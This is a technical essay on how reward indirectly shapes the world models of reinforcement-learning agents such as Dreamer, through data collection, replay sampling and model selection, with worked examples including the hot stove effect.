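# How reward shapes a world model through data collection and model selection

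## World models and what a stop-gradient blocks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called an agent, receives observations from an environment, chooses actions, and gets a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode or a longer run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many agents also learn a world model, which is the part of the agent trained to predict what happens next from the current state and an action. It is now nearly always a neural network. The agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them, which helps a great deal where real experience is slow or expensive to collect.

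The world model's predictions are the agent's beliefs, though calling them that implies nothing about consciousness. Beliefs should follow the evidence. Reward expresses what the designers want the agent to bring about, and a network that adjusted its predictions to get more reward could end up predicting pleasant outcomes regardless of the evidence. Designers therefore often put a stop-gradient between reward and the world model. This is an instruction that keeps the training signal of one part of a network from changing the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of another part. It blocks that direct route, but reward also affects which experience the agent gathers and which trained agents the developers keep, and both of these shape the world model. It is harder to say how large these indirect effects are and when they do harm.

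### The training cycle of the Dreamer agents

The Dreamer family of agents is a good example because its parts are clearly separated. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version as a loop of three operations, and the next two versions kept that loop.

1. **Act and store.** The policy acts in the environment, with some random noise on its actions so that it tries new things. The whole episode (observations, actions, rewards) goes into the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which training draws its batches. A few episodes of random behaviour fill the buffer at the start.
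2. **Fit the model on replayed batches.** Training draws stretches of old experience from the buffer and adjusts the world model to predict them better. In the second version, DreamerV2, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, used batches of 50 sequences, each 50 steps long, which they drew at random from the stored episodes. The model compresses each image into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next such state from the present one and the action.
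3. **Train the policy on imagined rollouts.** An imagined rollout is a sequence of predictions. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting state and reward, the policy picks again, and so on for 15 steps in DreamerV2. A further network, the critic, estimates the return that would follow after the last step. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted total.

The improved policy goes back to the environment and the loop starts again. For the third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define the return from time $t$ as

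$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997 .$$

With this discount, a reward 100 steps away counts about 74% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5% as much.

Imagined rollouts do not start just anywhere. They begin from states that came up while the world model was training on replayed experience, so the policy practises in the neighbourhood of what the buffer already holds. And the buffer keeps changing, since each new policy adds episodes of its own. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, who build on DreamerV3, call their setting "online learning with a changing replay distribution", and contrast it with learning from a fixed dataset. (Dreamer 4, a later member of the family, can learn from fixed recordings and so does without the first operation.)

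### Two losses and one blocked derivative

A loss is a number that training drives down by moving parameters along its derivative. Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the world model and $\theta$ for those of the policy, as the DreamerV3 paper does. (The 2019 paper uses $\theta$ for the model, which can confuse anyone who reads the two side by side.) Stripped of the machinery for images, the model's loss is

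$$L_{\text{model}}(\phi; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[-\ln p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the training distribution, which gives how often each combination of state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$ appears in the batches. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the next state that occurred. The formula has no term for how good the outcome was.

The policy's loss is the predicted return with its sign reversed:

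$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta; \phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\hat r_t$ is a predicted reward and the average runs over imagined rollouts. This loss depends on $\phi$ as well as on $\theta$, because the model's predictions produce the rollouts. There are thus two ways to lower it. One can change the policy so that it acts better, or change the predictions so that the same actions appear to turn out better. The derivative $\partial L_{\text{policy}}/\partial\phi$ gives directions for the latter, and it is the one to get rid of.

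The stop-gradient operator, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, passes a value on unchanged but counts as a constant when the software differentiates. Put $\mathrm{sg}(\phi)$ in place of $\phi$ in the policy's loss and

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi}\,L_{\text{policy}}\big(\theta; \mathrm{sg}(\phi)\big) = 0,$$

while the derivative with respect to $\theta$ survives. Leaving $\phi$ out of the policy's update has the same effect. Hafner and colleagues state the result for DreamerV2 in one line: the world model stays fixed during behaviour learning, so the gradients of the policy and the critic do not affect its representations.

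A toy calculation shows what the blocked derivative would do. Suppose an agent can open a box, and in its experience the box held a reward of 1 in 20% of cases and nothing otherwise. Let $q$ be the model's probability of finding the reward. The model's loss is $-0.2\ln q - 0.8\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.2$, as it should be. Suppose also that the policy always opens the box. The imagined return is then $q$ and the policy's loss is $-q$. Now add the two losses with equal weight and let both of them move $q$. Setting the derivative to zero,

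$$-\frac{0.2}{q} + \frac{0.8}{1-q} - 1 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q^2 = 0.2,$$

so the model settles at $q \approx 0.45$. The evidence is the same and the estimate has more than doubled. With the stop-gradient in place $q$ goes back to 0.2. (For a true frequency $p$ the distorted estimate is $\sqrt{p}$, which agrees with $p$ only at 0 and 1. Wishful thinking of this sort has room to work only where experience leaves some doubt.)

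Freezing the model's parameters should not be confused with cutting every gradient that passes through the model. The Dreamer papers use two methods for improving the policy. Under Reinforce, an old and general method, training samples some imagined actions and makes the ones that did better than expected more probable, so no derivative needs to pass through the imagined states. Under dynamics backpropagation the derivative runs backwards from a predicted reward, through the predicted state, to the action that led there:

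$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor is computed from the world model, with $\phi$ held fixed. It measures how the prediction would change if the action changed. The first Dreamer always trained its policy this way. DreamerV2 used Reinforce for Atari games and dynamics backpropagation for continuous control (moving simulated bodies), because each worked substantially better in that setting, and DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for everything. In all these cases, the policy's loss leaves $\phi$ unchanged. But the model's errors may affect the policy more when its gradient passes through the dynamics. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier work commonly avoided derivatives through the learned dynamics to be robust to such errors.

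These agents also use stop-gradients for unrelated reasons. DreamerV3's full model loss has one term that pulls the predicted state towards the state the encoder computes from the image. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's state towards the prediction. In each term, a stop-gradient holds the other state fixed. Both states belong to the world model, so these stop-gradients don't keep reward out of it.

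Reward still shapes the Dreamer world models through reward prediction. The models have to supply the rewards in imagined rollouts, so each contains a reward-prediction head, a small network that reads the compact state and outputs the expected reward. Hafner and colleagues include its error, $-\ln p_\phi(r_t \mid z_t, h_t)$, in the model's loss, along with the errors for the image and for whether the episode continues ($z_t$ and $h_t$ together make up the compact state). The gradient of the reward error also updates the shared layers, so the model learns to represent whatever helps to predict reward. In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues considered relying on this signal alone. They thought that reward prediction should be enough for control given a large and diverse dataset, but that with limited data, and especially with sparse rewards, the model would probably be better if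 it also learned about the observations that go along with reward.

In this direct route, reward is another quantity the model learns to predict. If the head predicts 5 and the actual reward is 1, training lowers the prediction. This can bias the model towards representing reward-related detail, but it doesn't tend to make the forecasts more optimistic. In principle, the route is also easy to remove by giving the reward predictor a separate network. The routes that matter for the rest of the argument would remain even if the world model had never been trained to predict reward.

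### The paths that remain

```
blocked:          predicted return --X--> parameters of the world model

data route:       reward --> policy --> actions taken
                         --> replay buffer --> world model

selection route:  reward --> return of each training run
                         --> settings, runs and checkpoints kept
                         --> world model
```

Take the data route first. If $k$ counts turns of the loop and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step, then

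$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\text{episodes gathered by } \pi_{\theta_k}\}, \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \phi_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{model}}(\phi_k; D_{k+1}),$$

with $D$ standing, loosely, for both the buffer and the batches that training draws from it. The policy parameters $\theta_k$ are what they are because of past rewards. The new episodes depend on $\theta_k$, and the update to $\phi$ depends on the new episodes. The blocked derivative is zero at every step of this and the reward still arrives. Another stop-gradient would not help, since what passes along the path is recorded experience and the software never differentiates through it.

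Two household robots with identical networks in identical flats might be given different rewards, one for clean floors and the other for healthy plants. After a month, the first would have a good model of dust and carpet edges but a poor one of taps, and the second would have the reverse. Each model would have learned only from things that really happened. Reward can also affect which experiences are replayed during training. DreamerV2 draws its sequences at random without regard to reward, but a designer may choose to replay some experiences more often, and that choice can depend on reward.

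In the selection route, reward shapes the world model when people or a program choose among trained agents. Training has an inner loop, which trains one agent, and an outer loop, which compares trained agents and decides which settings or weights to keep. Developers try several versions of an agent and keep what scores well, which is how DreamerV2 came about. Hafner and colleagues replaced the continuous internal states of the first Dreamer with discrete ones and rebalanced the terms of the model's loss, and they list which of their changes raised performance. Both changes were to the world model, but they were judged by game score. An agent with a more accurate model generally plays better, so accuracy mattered, but only so far as it increased return. Population-based training automates the comparison by copying high-scoring runs over low-scoring ones during training.

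### Influence, inaccuracy and optimisation

The claim that reward shapes the world model can mean at least three things, and people often overlook that they agree on one of them when they argue about it.

The weakest claim is that reward *influences* the model, meaning that the parameters $\phi$ would have been different if the reward had been different. This is almost trivially true for an agent that gathers its own data. It is true of both robots, and nothing has gone wrong with either of them.

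To say that reward makes the model *less accurate* is to say more, and it needs a comparison and a place to measure. Let $P$ be the true behaviour of the environment and $\mu$ the mix of states and actions on which someone wants good predictions. A natural measure of error is

$$\mathrm{err}_\mu(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

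where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. The claim is then that this error is larger than it would have been with the same amount of experience gathered in some other way, say at random. The answer can flip with $\mu$. On carpets, reward for clean floors has probably made the first robot's model *more* accurate than random wandering would have. On taps it has probably made it less accurate. A bare statement that reward corrupts (or sharpens) beliefs leaves out half of what one needs to check it.

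The strongest claim is that something is *being optimised to mislead*. This requires a process that favours an error because the error raises its score, and that would switch to a different error, or to none, if that scored higher. A bad prediction is not enough, even if reward caused it. The inner loop of DreamerV2 gives little support for such a claim. Its policy learns purely from imagined rollouts, and the world model doesn't update within a rollout. The return that the policy learns to raise therefore leaves out an action's effect on later training data and, through that data, on the model's later predictions. The policy can starve the model of experience in part of the environment, but it gets no credit for doing so. An outer loop could give the claim more support, because it scores whole training runs, and a run's return includes the effects of the model's predictions.

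### Does predictive learning keep "is" apart from "ought"?

The same question has come up on the forum LessWrong, mostly about brains. Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) sets out the two positions people tend to take. It is part of a series on valence, his term for the brain's running judgement of thoughts as good or bad. Byrnes describes the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner, with a world model that learns by predicting upcoming sensations and a separate system that learns decisions from reward.

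In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the preceding post, Byrnes links this division to the distinction between what is and what ought to be, which philosophers trace to Hume. Prediction errors move beliefs towards agreement with the senses, not necessarily towards more reward. In his example, people do not spend the day opening their wallets in the expectation of finding them stuffed with cash. When they look and see that a wallet is not, the belief updates whether they like it or not, as in the box calculation with the stop-gradient in place.

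Goals still affect what a learner looks at, and so what it learns. Byrnes himself calls this a loophole. Decisions about where to go, what to read and whom to talk to determine the data on which the world model trains. Someone who would like to believe that socialists tend to be violent cannot adopt the belief at will, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. Ordinary predictive learning from those stories will then produce the belief.

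That example goes beyond anything in DreamerV2's policy training. The newsreader wants a particular belief and picks his evidence to get it, so this is optimisation in the strong sense. It requires a planner that can foresee changes in its own beliefs and prefers some to others. Byrnes thinks that such motivated reasoning is rarer where mistakes have prompt consequences. Hardly anyone deceives himself about whether he packed an umbrella, because he will get wet, but people get no such correction in politics. He expects future AI to have motivated reasoning too, but adds that it may not matter very much.

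He also describes a second path, in which valence is one more sensation for the world model to predict. A person who likes religion in general but dislikes Scientology may come to feel that Scientology is not really a religion, because the dislike itself affects how the mind categorizes things. Dreamer's reward-prediction head is the nearest counterpart, though it is much cruder.

The two positions are compatible. The first is right about the update $\nabla_\phi L_{\text{model}}(\phi; D)$ for a given $D$, and the second is right about where $D$ comes from. Byrnes's *Introduction* (2023) to the series takes roughly this view, with valence playing a less foundational part in beliefs than in desires, but still an important one. People can reasonably dispute the size of the effect, which depends on whether the experience that the policy leaves out would have changed the model's predictions. A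 robot will learn about gravity and walls whatever its reward, because they turn up in nearly any stream of experience, but it may not learn what lies behind a door that its policy never has reason to open.

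## How the training data determine what the model learns

A stop-gradient lets the world model fit its data as closely as it can. Its predictions then depend on which data it is trained on and whether it can fit all of them at once.

### The best fit

Suppose that training has unlimited data from a training distribution $D$ and always finds the parameters with the lowest loss. The model then ends at

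$$\phi^*(D)=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[-\ln p_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big]=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\phi)\big].$$

The two averages differ only by the randomness of the environment, which no choice of $\phi$ can reduce, so the same $\phi$ minimises both. The best fit is therefore the model with the smallest average divergence from the truth, weighted by $D$. An error about something that fills 30% of the batches adds 30 times as much to that average as an equal error about something that fills 1%.

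Three factors make up those weights:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{v(s,a)\,k(s,a)\,w(s,a)}{Z}.$$

Here $v$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, $k$ is the chance that the replay buffer still holds such a visit, $w$ is the weight the sampler gives it, and $Z$ scales the total to 1.

Reward can act on all three. Take the household robot that gets its reward for clean floors, and say it has spent 90% of its steps on carpets and 10% at the taps. Most of the tap visits date from early training, before the policy had learned where the reward was, and the buffer has already discarded half of them. It still holds all the carpet visits. The sampler also draws high-return episodes twice as often, and those are the carpet ones. The products are $0.9\times1\times2=1.8$ for carpets and $0.1\times0.5\times1=0.05$ for taps, so taps fill 2.7% of the batches. The loss still has no term for reward.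 (The policy depends in turn on the fitted model, and a policy and a best fit that sustain each other form what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium.)

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Whether these weights matter depends on the model family. The simplest case in which they do is a misspecified model, one whose family contains no exact description of the environment. Let the truth be $y=x^2$ and let the model be a straight line, $y=a+bx$, with Gaussian noise of fixed size. Minimising $-\ln p$ is then ordinary least squares, which gives

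$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},\qquad a=\mathbb{E}[x^2]-b\,\mathbb{E}[x].$$

If one policy spreads its visits evenly over $[0,1]$, the variance and the covariance are both $1/12$, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is $1/3-1/2=-1/6$. If another policy finds its reward further along and spreads its visits evenly over $[1,2]$, the variance is still $1/12$ but the covariance is $1/4$, so the slope is 3 and the intercept is $7/3-9/2=-13/6$.

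| | Prediction at $x=0$ | Prediction at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 4 |
| Line fitted on $[0,1]$ | −1/6 ≈ −0.17 | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 |
| Line fitted on $[1,2]$ | −13/6 ≈ −2.17 | 23/6 ≈ 3.83 |

Each line fits well on the interval its data came from, where its mean squared error is $1/180$, and poorly on the other interval, where the error is $241/180$. The fitting procedure does not favour high or low values of $y$. The reward determined where the large errors fall solely by changing the policy, and therefore which interval the data came from.

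More data from the same intervals won't improve either line, because both are already the best fit to unlimited data. Changing the mix does help. With 90% of the data from $[1,2]$ and 10% from $[0,1]$, the best line predicts about −1.21 at $x=0$, where its error is a little under half smaller than that of the line fitted only to $[1,2]$. More data in the same proportions would not reduce the error further.

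If the model also has a squared term, $y=a+bx+cx^2$, fitting it to data from either interval gives $a=b=0$ and $c=1$. The two policies' models therefore make the same predictions everywhere, including in places the policies never visited.

### Scarce data

A model that can represent the true probabilities may still estimate them poorly where it has little data. Suppose an event has probability 0.2 in each of two regions, and the model keeps a separate estimate for each. The policy has visited the first region 9,900 times and the second 100 times. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. It is 0.4 percentage points in the first region and 4 points in the second. An even split of the 10,000 visits would have given just under 0.6 points in both.

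These errors have no systematic direction, as long as the number of visits doesn't depend on the outcomes of those visits. They shrink over time, but slowly where the policy seldom goes. If the second region gets 1% of visits, the two regions together need 990,000 visits before its estimate is as good as the first region's is now.

Replaying the rare visits more often can't make up for having so few of them. Drawing them 99 times as often would give both regions equal weight in the loss, but the model would train on the same 100 outcomes repeatedly, and the estimate would still be uncertain by 4 points. Weighting does help when a model has to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another, as the straight line does.

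### When the data route closes

Three conditions together make the best fit independent of the reward:

1. The model family contains the truth.
2. Every state and action that matters keeps a positive weight in $D$.
3. There are enough data, and training gets to the minimum of the loss.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where the prediction equals the truth. If some $\phi$ makes it zero everywhere, that $\phi$ minimises the average under any weights, and any other minimiser must make the same predictions wherever the weight is positive. So even if reward changes $D$, the minimiser will still predict the truth.

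Two assumptions are easy to miss. First, the weights must depend only on the state and action, not on what happened next. Sampling by return violates this, as the box example will show. Second, the true model must minimise the loss. Jiang's *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a counterexample for a loss that scores a model only by the rewards it predicts over several steps, often called the MuZero loss after a game-playing program. In the example, the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, while in C the rewards are reversed. A third state, B, gives ½ for either action but never occurs. The true model predicts A or C at random, so with random actions its predicted reward is wrong half the time, for an average squared error of ½. A false model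 that always predicts B is off by ½ every time, so its average squared error is only ¼. The false model therefore has the lower loss however much data there is, but its estimate of the best policy's value is ½ when the real value is 1.

With finite data the second condition needs sharpening, since a tiny positive weight isn't much use. In the notation for error introduced earlier,

$$\mathrm{err}_\mu(\phi)\;\le\;\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{err}_D(\phi).$$

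If the two regions of the last example matter equally, the ratio is $0.5/0.01=50$. Even if the error on the training distribution is small, the error on the mix that matters is then only guaranteed to be at most 50 times as large. Jiang's sketch of the standard guarantee has the same form. If the model family contains the truth and there is enough data, the error on the data is small, and a bounded ratio limits how much larger it can be under the policy of interest.

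*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), gives a related bound on the gap between a policy's return inside the model and its real return. The bound has two terms, one for the model's error on the data and one for how far the policy has moved from the policy that gathered the data. These terms identify sources of the gap, but the bound is too loose to estimate its size. With DreamerV3's discount and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 333, yet the first term alone is at least that large unless the model's average error is below about five millionths of a nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

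### Why large networks meet the first condition only approximately

Misspecification can affect neural networks as well as straight-line models. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, but the size needed depends on the environment. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments the error may not fall to zero even with infinite data, because the model has limited capacity or the wrong form. For example, a network that outputs a single predicted next state cannot represent both possible outcomes of a coin toss.

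Two design choices in DreamerV3 stop the loss from pushing the model all the way to exact predictions. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the predicted probabilities of the next internal state, so the model can never be certain what that state will be. They also switch off the loss on the predicted dynamics whenever it falls below 1 nat, so that training can concentrate on the images and rewards. Larger versions of DreamerV3, from 12 million up to 400 million parameters, scored higher and needed less experience. This fits the idea that the models are short of capacity, though larger networks may simply be easier to train.

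The clearest evidence for a shortage comes from an experiment with distracting detail. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber put simulated robots in front of backgrounds made of randomly coloured grids. The time step and the robot's last action determined which of 2,500 backgrounds appeared, so the background was fully predictable, but it was of no use for the task. DreamerV3's average score fell from 521 to 158 for making a simulated cheetah run, and from 867 to 5 for making a one-legged hopper stand. Its reconstructed images reproduced the background accurately and left out the cheetah.

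A control run supports this explanation. DreamerV3 learned the task well when the same backgrounds appeared in random order, which no model could learn to predict. The harm came from detail that the model could learn, because learning it used up capacity. The image loss probably contributed too. It weights all pixels equally, and the background fills most of the picture, so reconstructing the cheetah accurately reduces the loss only slightly. Hutson and colleagues used only three training runs per task, but the drops in performance are far larger than the spread between runs.

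The straight-line example therefore applies less strongly to a large network. Where the network can't model everything accurately, $D$ determines what it models less accurately.

### What replay rules do to the weights

**Uniform sampling.** DreamerV3 fills each batch first with newly gathered sequences, then with sequences drawn uniformly at random from the buffer. The sampler ignores reward, so $w$ is nearly constant and reward affects the model's loss only through the states the agent visits.

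**Limited buffer size.** DreamerV3's buffer holds 5 million steps, and its training run in the video game Minecraft lasted 100 million. If the buffer discards its oldest steps first, as is usual, the model finishes training on the last 5% of its experience. This rule doesn't depend on reward either, but it makes the training data depend more on the current policy. Places that an early, unskilled policy visited and later policies avoid drop to zero weight, so the second condition fails for them. The network may still predict them accurately for a while, but nothing in the loss keeps those predictions accurate.

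Even things the policy is after can become scarce. At the end of training the Minecraft agents found diamonds, the final goal, in 0.4% of episodes. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, so the buffer holds about 139 full-length episodes, and on average about half of one episode with a diamond in it. (It holds more if the player often dies early.)

**Overweighting of early data.** Sampling evenly from the buffer at each moment still uses early steps more than late ones over a whole run, because early steps are in the buffer for longer. Suppose training draws $r$ stored steps for every new one and the buffer keeps everything. When the buffer holds $u$ steps, each has a chance of about $r/u$ of being drawn per new step. Summed to the end of the run at time $N$, this gives a step collected at time $t$ an expected $r\ln(N/t)$ uses. A step collected 1% of the way through the run gets about $4.6r$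 uses, while one collected 90% of the way through gets about $0.105r$, a ratio of about 44.

This can do harm because the network may not always be able to relearn. Qiao, Lyu and Li, in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, call the problem the primacy bias of the world model. They studied MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on short rollouts from a group of seven learned models. On the hopper task, where the models are usually updated once every 250 steps, doubling the update rate made little difference, but the agent did much worse at five and ten times the usual rate. Updating the policy more often helped until the rate got very high.

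Qiao and colleagues tested whether worse data explained the weaker agent's performance. They used the policy from a failed run to fill the starting buffer of a new run with the same high update rate. The new run learned faster, reached a higher return and had lower model error. The failed policy's data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the fault probably lay with the network that had been through the early training.

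Qiao and colleagues address this bias with world-model resetting. Every 20,000 steps they replace the last two hidden layers of each model with random values, keep the buffer, and resume training. At ten times the usual update rate, this improved the return on three of four simulated-robot tasks and left the fourth about the same. Late in training, the reset models also had lower error on data from a separately trained, nearly optimal agent. With a partial reset, DreamerV2's typical score on 20 control tasks rose only slightly, from 762 to 783, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. That comparison used the best update rate for each method, and Qiao and colleagues say the benefit is greater at high rates. They also say that resetting helps only when the bias is strong, and that it is hard to apply to complicated networks such as transformers.

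Early data come from a policy that reward has barely shaped. Overweighting them therefore weakens the current reward's influence on the model, but leaves the model better suited to an early policy than to the current one. Resetting the model reverses both effects. Qiao and colleagues describe resetting as a way of forgetting that lets the model fit the current policy's data, which improves the return and also strengthens reward's influence through data collection.

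**Priority by model error.** A sampler can favor the experience that the world model predicts worst. Reward then affects $w$ only through the error of a reward-prediction head, if the model has one, and the sampling helps keep the model from neglecting rare or difficult experience. But it also biases the model's estimates. In the earlier example, a box holds a reward in 20% of cases. If the sampler draws each outcome in proportion to its current loss, it draws the reward too often, because the rarer outcome has a higher loss, and the estimated probability of a reward settles at about 0.36. If the box held a reward in 80% of cases, the estimate would settle at about 0.64. The model overestimates the probability of the rarer outcome, whether or not that outcome is the reward. Dividing each example's loss by its sampling weight removes the bias.

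Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay improved DreamerV3, but they kept uniform sampling because it was easier to implement. The best-known form of prioritised replay ranks experience by the error in an estimate of future reward. If the same batches train the world model, reward directly affects the model's weights. An agent can avoid this by drawing separate batches for the world model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses one sampling rule for the world model and another for the policy and critic.

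*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents BOOM, a method that trains a policy to imitate a planner's actions and gives more weight to actions with higher expected returns. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) classes BOOM among the methods that bring the policy closer to the planner. The weighting applies to the policy's loss, so it affects the world model only later, through the data that the changed policy helps to collect.

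Using the same weights for the world model would be a different matter. Suppose that the sampler draws episodes in which the box paid out four times as often as the others. The batches then contain $0.2\times4=0.8$ parts reward to 0.8 parts nothing, and the model settles at $q=0.5$. In general it learns

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s,a,s')$$

in place of $P$. The stop-gradient is in place, the family contains the truth and the data are unlimited, and the model is still too optimistic. Unlike the straight line's errors, this one points in the direction of the reward.

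Haghgoo and colleagues do this on purpose. Their method, as described by Wei and colleagues, weights the model's loss by the return of the whole trajectory. In the box example, empty boxes would get a weight of zero, and the model would become certain of a reward. The method corrects for this when training the policy by multiplying each imagined reward by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the model. Here the ratio is $0.2/1$, so the estimated return is correctly 0.2. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the ratio. The correction was crucial to the method's performance.

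Two other methods in the survey train the model and the policy on a single objective, and the resulting models overestimate the probability of reaching high-value states. In the first, by Chow and colleagues, the best model is proportional to $P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$, where $V$ is the expected return from the next state. For the box, this gives a probability of about 0.40. Both methods penalize the policy for imagined transitions that the model makes too likely, and both beat MBPO on simulated-robot tasks. A biased model can therefore be useful to an agent that allows for the bias, but its predictions would mislead anyone who took them as estimates of the true probabilities.

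### Model losses that the policy shapes

Other methods adapt the model's loss to the current policy and leave the sampler unchanged. The mildest kind multiplies each example's loss by a measure of its relevance to that policy. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that a model trained evenly on all its data does worse on the newest data than on the rest. One remedy weights each state-action pair by how often the current policy visits it, divided by how often it appears in the data. This replaces the old visiting frequencies with the current policy's. In the straight-line example, when the policy moved to $[1,2]$, the model would immediately learn the line with slope 3 and lose its fit on $[0,1]$.

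A more radical approach is to use a value-aware loss, which doesn't require the model to describe the environment. The model only needs to predict next states that have the same value as the real ones. If a dripping tap and a dry one have the same value to the floor-cleaning robot, the model can confuse them without penalty. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a widely used agent that partly follows this approach. Its world model never reconstructs observations, and learns by predicting its own next internal state, the reward, and the long-run value. In the version of the algorithm given in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), the target for the value depends on the action that the current policy would choose, so changing the policy changes what the model has to predict. By contrast, when Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from DreamerV3's internal states, they found that its performance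 depended mostly on reconstructing observations, and much less on predicting reward and value.

Hutson and colleagues handle the distracting backgrounds with an approach between these. They keep the image loss but weight each pixel by how strongly the policy's action depends on it, averaging the weights over each object in the picture. They also penalise the image encoder for storing the robot's last action, which the model already receives separately. The cheetah's score rose from 158 to 383 with the predictable backgrounds and from 521 to 712 without them. On the hopper, only one run in three succeeded.

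It is hard to say how much of this is due to the policy-shaped weights. Without grouping pixels into objects, the score against the backgrounds was 379 with the weights alone and 324 with the encoder penalty alone, but only 188 with both. Each configuration was run three times, which is too few to separate their contributions precisely.

Hutson and colleagues give 90% of the weight to the pixels that the policy uses and spread the other 10% evenly over the image. They explain that without some even weight, training can get stuck with a bad policy and a bad world model. If the policy didn't yet use the cheetah's leg, for example, the leg would get no weight and the model wouldn't learn to represent it. The policy then couldn't start using the leg, because its only input is what the model represents.

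## Errors that persist because the policy stays away

Chance errors in a world model have no systematic direction as long as the number of visits to a place doesn't depend on what the agent finds there. For an agent that learns from reward, it usually does, because the agent returns to places where it has received reward and leaves places where it hasn't. If early good luck makes an estimate too high, the agent keeps visiting and the error is exposed, but an estimate that is too low because of early bad luck stays low because the agent stops visiting.

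### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth exactly 0 and a risky one with normally distributed payoffs, whose true mean is also 0 and whose standard deviation is 1. The agent estimates the value of the risky option by averaging the payoffs it has seen. It tries the risky option once. After a positive payoff it tries again and averages the two. After a negative one it turns to the safe option and keeps the estimate it has. Write $x_1$ for the first payoff, and let $\mathbf 1$ equal 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise. Then

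$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x_1\mathbf 1_{x_1<0}]}_{-0.40}+\tfrac12\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[x_1\mathbf 1_{x_1>0}]}_{+0.40}\approx-0.20 .$$

Because the second payoff has a mean of 0, its only effect on the average estimate is to halve the positive errors, while the negative errors keep their full size. If a positive first payoff leads to nine more draws, the average estimate is −0.36, and with unlimited further draws it is −0.40. More data make the average estimate worse here because they correct only the positive errors.

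An agent that reconsiders after every draw ends up with an even lower estimate. Suppose it stays with the risky option while its running average is above 0 and leaves for good once the average falls below 0. If the true mean is 0, the running average is certain to fall below 0 eventually, so every agent ends with an estimate that is too low, by about 0.47 on average. The rule also reduces reward when the risky option is better. If that option's true mean were 0.5, half a standard deviation above the safe option's, 31% of agents would leave after the first draw and about 47% would leave eventually.

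Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and slow to change, which others had attributed to character. The arithmetic partly supports them, because the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so an agent that weighs gains and losses equally can still learn to avoid variable options.

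The agent need not abandon the risky option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws $k$ payoffs, with average $\bar x_1$, and then $n(\bar x_1)$ more, where $n$ is at least 1 and rises with $\bar x_1$. An animal that searches for one kind of plant, for example, will still come across some of another kind that it likes less. Let $w=k/(k+n)$ be the weight of the early payoffs in the final average $\bar x_2$. The later payoffs have the true mean $u$, whatever came before, so

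$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2]-u=\mathrm{Cov}(\bar x_1,\,w).$$

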